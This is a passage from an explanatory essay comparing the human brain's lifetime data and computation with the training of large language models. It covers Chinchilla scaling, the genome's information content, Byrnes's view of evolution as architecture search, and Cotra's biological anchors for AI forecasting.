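| Words a well-read 20-year-old has heard or read | 5 × 10⁸ | 1/3.8 million |
| What a person can act on, at 10 bits a second | 1.7 × 10⁹ | 1/1.2 million |
| Glances | 5 × 10¹¹ | 1/3,800 |
| Both optic nerves, Raichle's rate | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 1/6 |
| Both optic nerves, Koch's rate | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 1.5 times |
| Both optic nerves, Zheng and Meister's ceiling | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 17 times |
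| Capacity of the cones, both eyes | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 270 times |

The totals differ by a factor of a billion. Counting words suggests that the brain has far too little data, while counting signals in the optic nerve suggests that it has about as much as it needs. Counting glances gives a result in between, but only because of how engineers usually divide images into pieces.

For language alone, the shortage is harder to explain away. Suppose that only 6% of the brain's synapses deal with language. They would still need 1.2 × 10¹⁴ tokens. The brain is also sparse. By Lennie's energy budget, only one cortical neuron in 312 can send a strong signal at any moment. In Nesov's two figures, the ideal number of tokens per active parameter rises roughly with the square root of the sparsity. If that held for the brain, it would need about 18 times fewer tokens than a dense model with as many parameters:

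1.2 × 10¹⁴ ÷ √312 ≈ 7 × 10¹² tokens

This is still about 13,000 times what a well-read 20-year-old has heard and read.

### Short of data, or better at using it

The Chinchilla formula also suggests that the brain's size does not explain why children need so few words to learn language, because extra synapses would hardly help with so little text. For a dense model with 10¹⁴ parameters and the 20-year-old's 530 million tokens, the error from too little data would be about 200 times the error from too few parameters. With 99.9% fewer parameters, the model's avoidable error would be only 5% higher.

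It would also be odd for evolution to have kept them. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, so an animal benefits from a small network with plenty of training for the same reason an AI company does, which is that a small network takes less energy to run.

Millidge describes the brain as a set of 10 to 15 very large specialised models, each trained on little data, and considers two explanations for how it learns so well. The brain may make up for scarce data with a huge number of parameters, or it may follow a different scaling law, in which data matters less. Millidge thinks the second is more likely, perhaps with some of the first. One reason is that evolution strongly favoured efficient learning, whereas AI developers were for years limited more by computation than by data. Another is that small monkeys and people probably receive similar amounts of sight and sound,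 yet evolution kept enlarging the visual and auditory cortex, which would have been wasteful if lack of data were the main limit on learning.

The argument about monkeys is suggestive at best. A larger visual cortex might help an animal see finer detail or react better without helping it learn more from each glance, and people have a much longer childhood than monkeys in which to learn. Frank's finding that word learning speeds up far more in toddlers than in GPT-2 is more direct evidence that toddlers and GPT-2 follow different laws.

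AI developers may also soon have more parameters than their data can support. Nesov projected that a model in 2028 would have 240 trillion parameters, more than the low estimate of the brain's synapses, and 4.5 times less text than ideal. After McCandlish's statement, Nesov lowered some of the computing forecasts behind such projections.

### Evolution as an earlier stage of training

People often explain how the brain learns from so little data by saying that evolution has already trained it. In AI, pretraining is the main stage of training, which gives all of a model's parameters useful values. If evolution did the same for the brain, a newborn's synapses would already have useful strengths, set over hundreds of millions of years.

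The genome is too small to specify each of the brain's synapses individually. Even by Zheng and Meister's generous estimate, it holds only about 6 × 10⁹ bits (0.8 gigabytes), or one bit for every 17,000 of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses. V4-Pro's parameters take up 3.2 terabytes at 16 bits each, about 4,000 times as much as the genome.

This limit still leaves room for much inborn knowledge. At 4 bits each, 0.8 gigabytes could hold 1.6 billion parameters, enough for a small working language model. A genome can also contain compact rules that build large, regular structures, such as the retina's repeated circuits. But the same genome has to build the rest of the body, and little of it can be specific to human thought. People and chimpanzees differ at roughly 35 million single letters of DNA. A list of these differences would take about 40 megabytes, and most of them probably have no effect on the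 brain. There are also larger differences, but together they are still a small part of the genome.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, argues that evolution is more like a search over network designs, learning rules and goals than like pretraining. Byrnes thinks the cortex, striatum and cerebellum are learning systems that evolution did not pretrain, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain built-in reflexes, such as vomiting, which work much like a thermostat.

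One critic objected that inborn wiring, such as the connections that carry signals from the eyes to the same part of the cortex in everyone, narrows what a brain can learn so much that it resembles pretraining. Byrnes replied that the design of an artificial network also has a huge effect on what it learns. A 12-layer network that reuses its parameters across an image will end up very different from a fully connected one, even with the same training data, but nobody calls the choice between them pretraining. The critic then agreed that evolution doesn't supply working synaptic strengths.

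The genome's size supports Byrnes's view for the great majority of synapses. But the line between design and pretraining is blurred, because a foal can walk within hours of birth, which it could not do if all its connections started with random strengths.

Byrnes's view also implies that a comparison that includes evolution should include the research behind V4-Pro's design. That design came out of years of experiments at many companies and universities, and the 10²⁵ FLOP for V4-Pro's training doesn't include any of them.

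### Cotra's anchors

In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra, then Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, forecast when companies could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution. Her starting points, which she called biological anchors, included both a lifetime and evolution. Carlsmith wrote his study of the brain partly to supply estimates for this work.

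The lifetime anchor starts from the 10²⁴ FLOP a brain does by age 32. The evolution anchor adds up the computation of all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history. Cotra estimated that all the animals alive at one time do about 10²⁵ FLOP/s, which comes to about 10⁴¹ FLOP over roughly a billion years. The two anchors are 17 orders of magnitude apart, so they are of little use without a judgement about which is closer to the truth.

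Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of 5% and the evolution anchor 10%. She gave most of the weight to anchors whose compute estimates fell between those two. These based the future model's size on the brain's estimated FLOP/s, then used scaling laws to estimate how much data, and therefore computation, training would need. Another anchor assumed the model would have about as many parameters as the genome has bytes.

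The low weight for the lifetime anchor looks reasonable in hindsight. V4-Pro used ten times the lifetime anchor's computation, and models that used about as much as a human lifetime, such as Chinchilla, could not do everything an adult can. The anchor assumes a learning method as good as the brain's, on a network that evolution has already designed. The evolution anchor assumes that developers would have to repeat evolution's search by trial and error. Its 10⁴¹ FLOP is closer to an upper bound than to an estimate, because developers can calculate which way to change each parameter and copy one another's designs.

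The anchors in between depend most on the scaling law, and Cotra published them before the Chinchilla result. Training a model with 10¹⁴ parameters on 20 tokens per parameter would take 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Epoch AI finds that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued, companies would get from Grok 4's total to 10³⁰ FLOP in about five years, but they would also need 60 times as many tokens as V4-Pro's corpus contains.

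### What has no counterpart in a training run

A training program shuffles its corpus, so each batch mixes recipes, court rulings and computer code, while a person experiences one moment after another, each much like the last. Artificial networks that learn from a stream like this tend to lose earlier skills as they pick up new ones, but people mostly don't. The brain also has no equivalent of V4-Pro's roughly 350,000 parameter updates, because different synapses change at different times and some are always changing.

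Sleep complicates the count further. When a rat runs along a track, cells in its hippocampus spike in an order that follows its path. During sleep, the same cells often repeat the sequence roughly ten or more times faster. This replay probably helps the brain store memories, and it resembles extra passes over a corpus, such as the ten that BabyLM allows, so it should count towards the brain's training steps but not its data. Eight hours of replay at ten times normal speed would cover a 16-hour day five times. Replay happens in short bursts, so the true number is much lower, although the brain may replay important events more often than others. The lifetime total of 10²⁴ FLOP already includes computation during sleep.

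People also choose much of their own data. A child who wonders what is under a stone can lift it and see something that might never appear in a random sample of scenes. Some AI systems produce their own experience too, but this doesn't reduce the amount they need. According to Carlsmith, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing itself about five million times. A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would complete about 180,000.

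Finally, companies train a model and then let people use it, usually without changing its parameters. Brains learn and act at the same time, so the 10²⁴ FLOP of a human lifetime include everything a person does and learns, while V4-Pro's 10²⁵ FLOP cover only training. Each token V4-Pro reads or writes for a customer takes about another 10¹¹ FLOP, so ten trillion tokens of use add as much computation as a human lifetime.

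### Which comparisons survive

A comparison is useful if its direction stays the same across the plausible range of inputs. Training Grok 4 took at least five times as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime, anywhere in Carlsmith's main range of estimates for the brain. Training V4-Pro probably also took more than a lifetime's computation, but it took less if the estimate at the top of the range is right. The result for Grok 4 would reverse only if a brain needed more than 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which it would if dendrites did nearly as much computation as the highest estimates assume.

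The comparison of words is more reliable because it doesn't depend on what a synapse does. V4-Pro's training text is about 62,000 times as much as a well-read 20-year-old has taken in, and still thousands of times as much after large deductions for code, repeats and machine-written text.

The number of synapses is useful for estimating how much memory a brain simulation needs, but not for predicting how large an AI model has to be. The ratio of tokens to parameters is the least reliable of these figures, because the number of tokens varies by a factor of a billion depending on what counts as a token, and nobody has measured how many of the brain's parameters are independent. Chinchilla's rule therefore can't show whether the brain as a whole has too little data, but it does show that a language model trained in the usual way could not learn as much as a person does from as few words, however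 many parameters it had.
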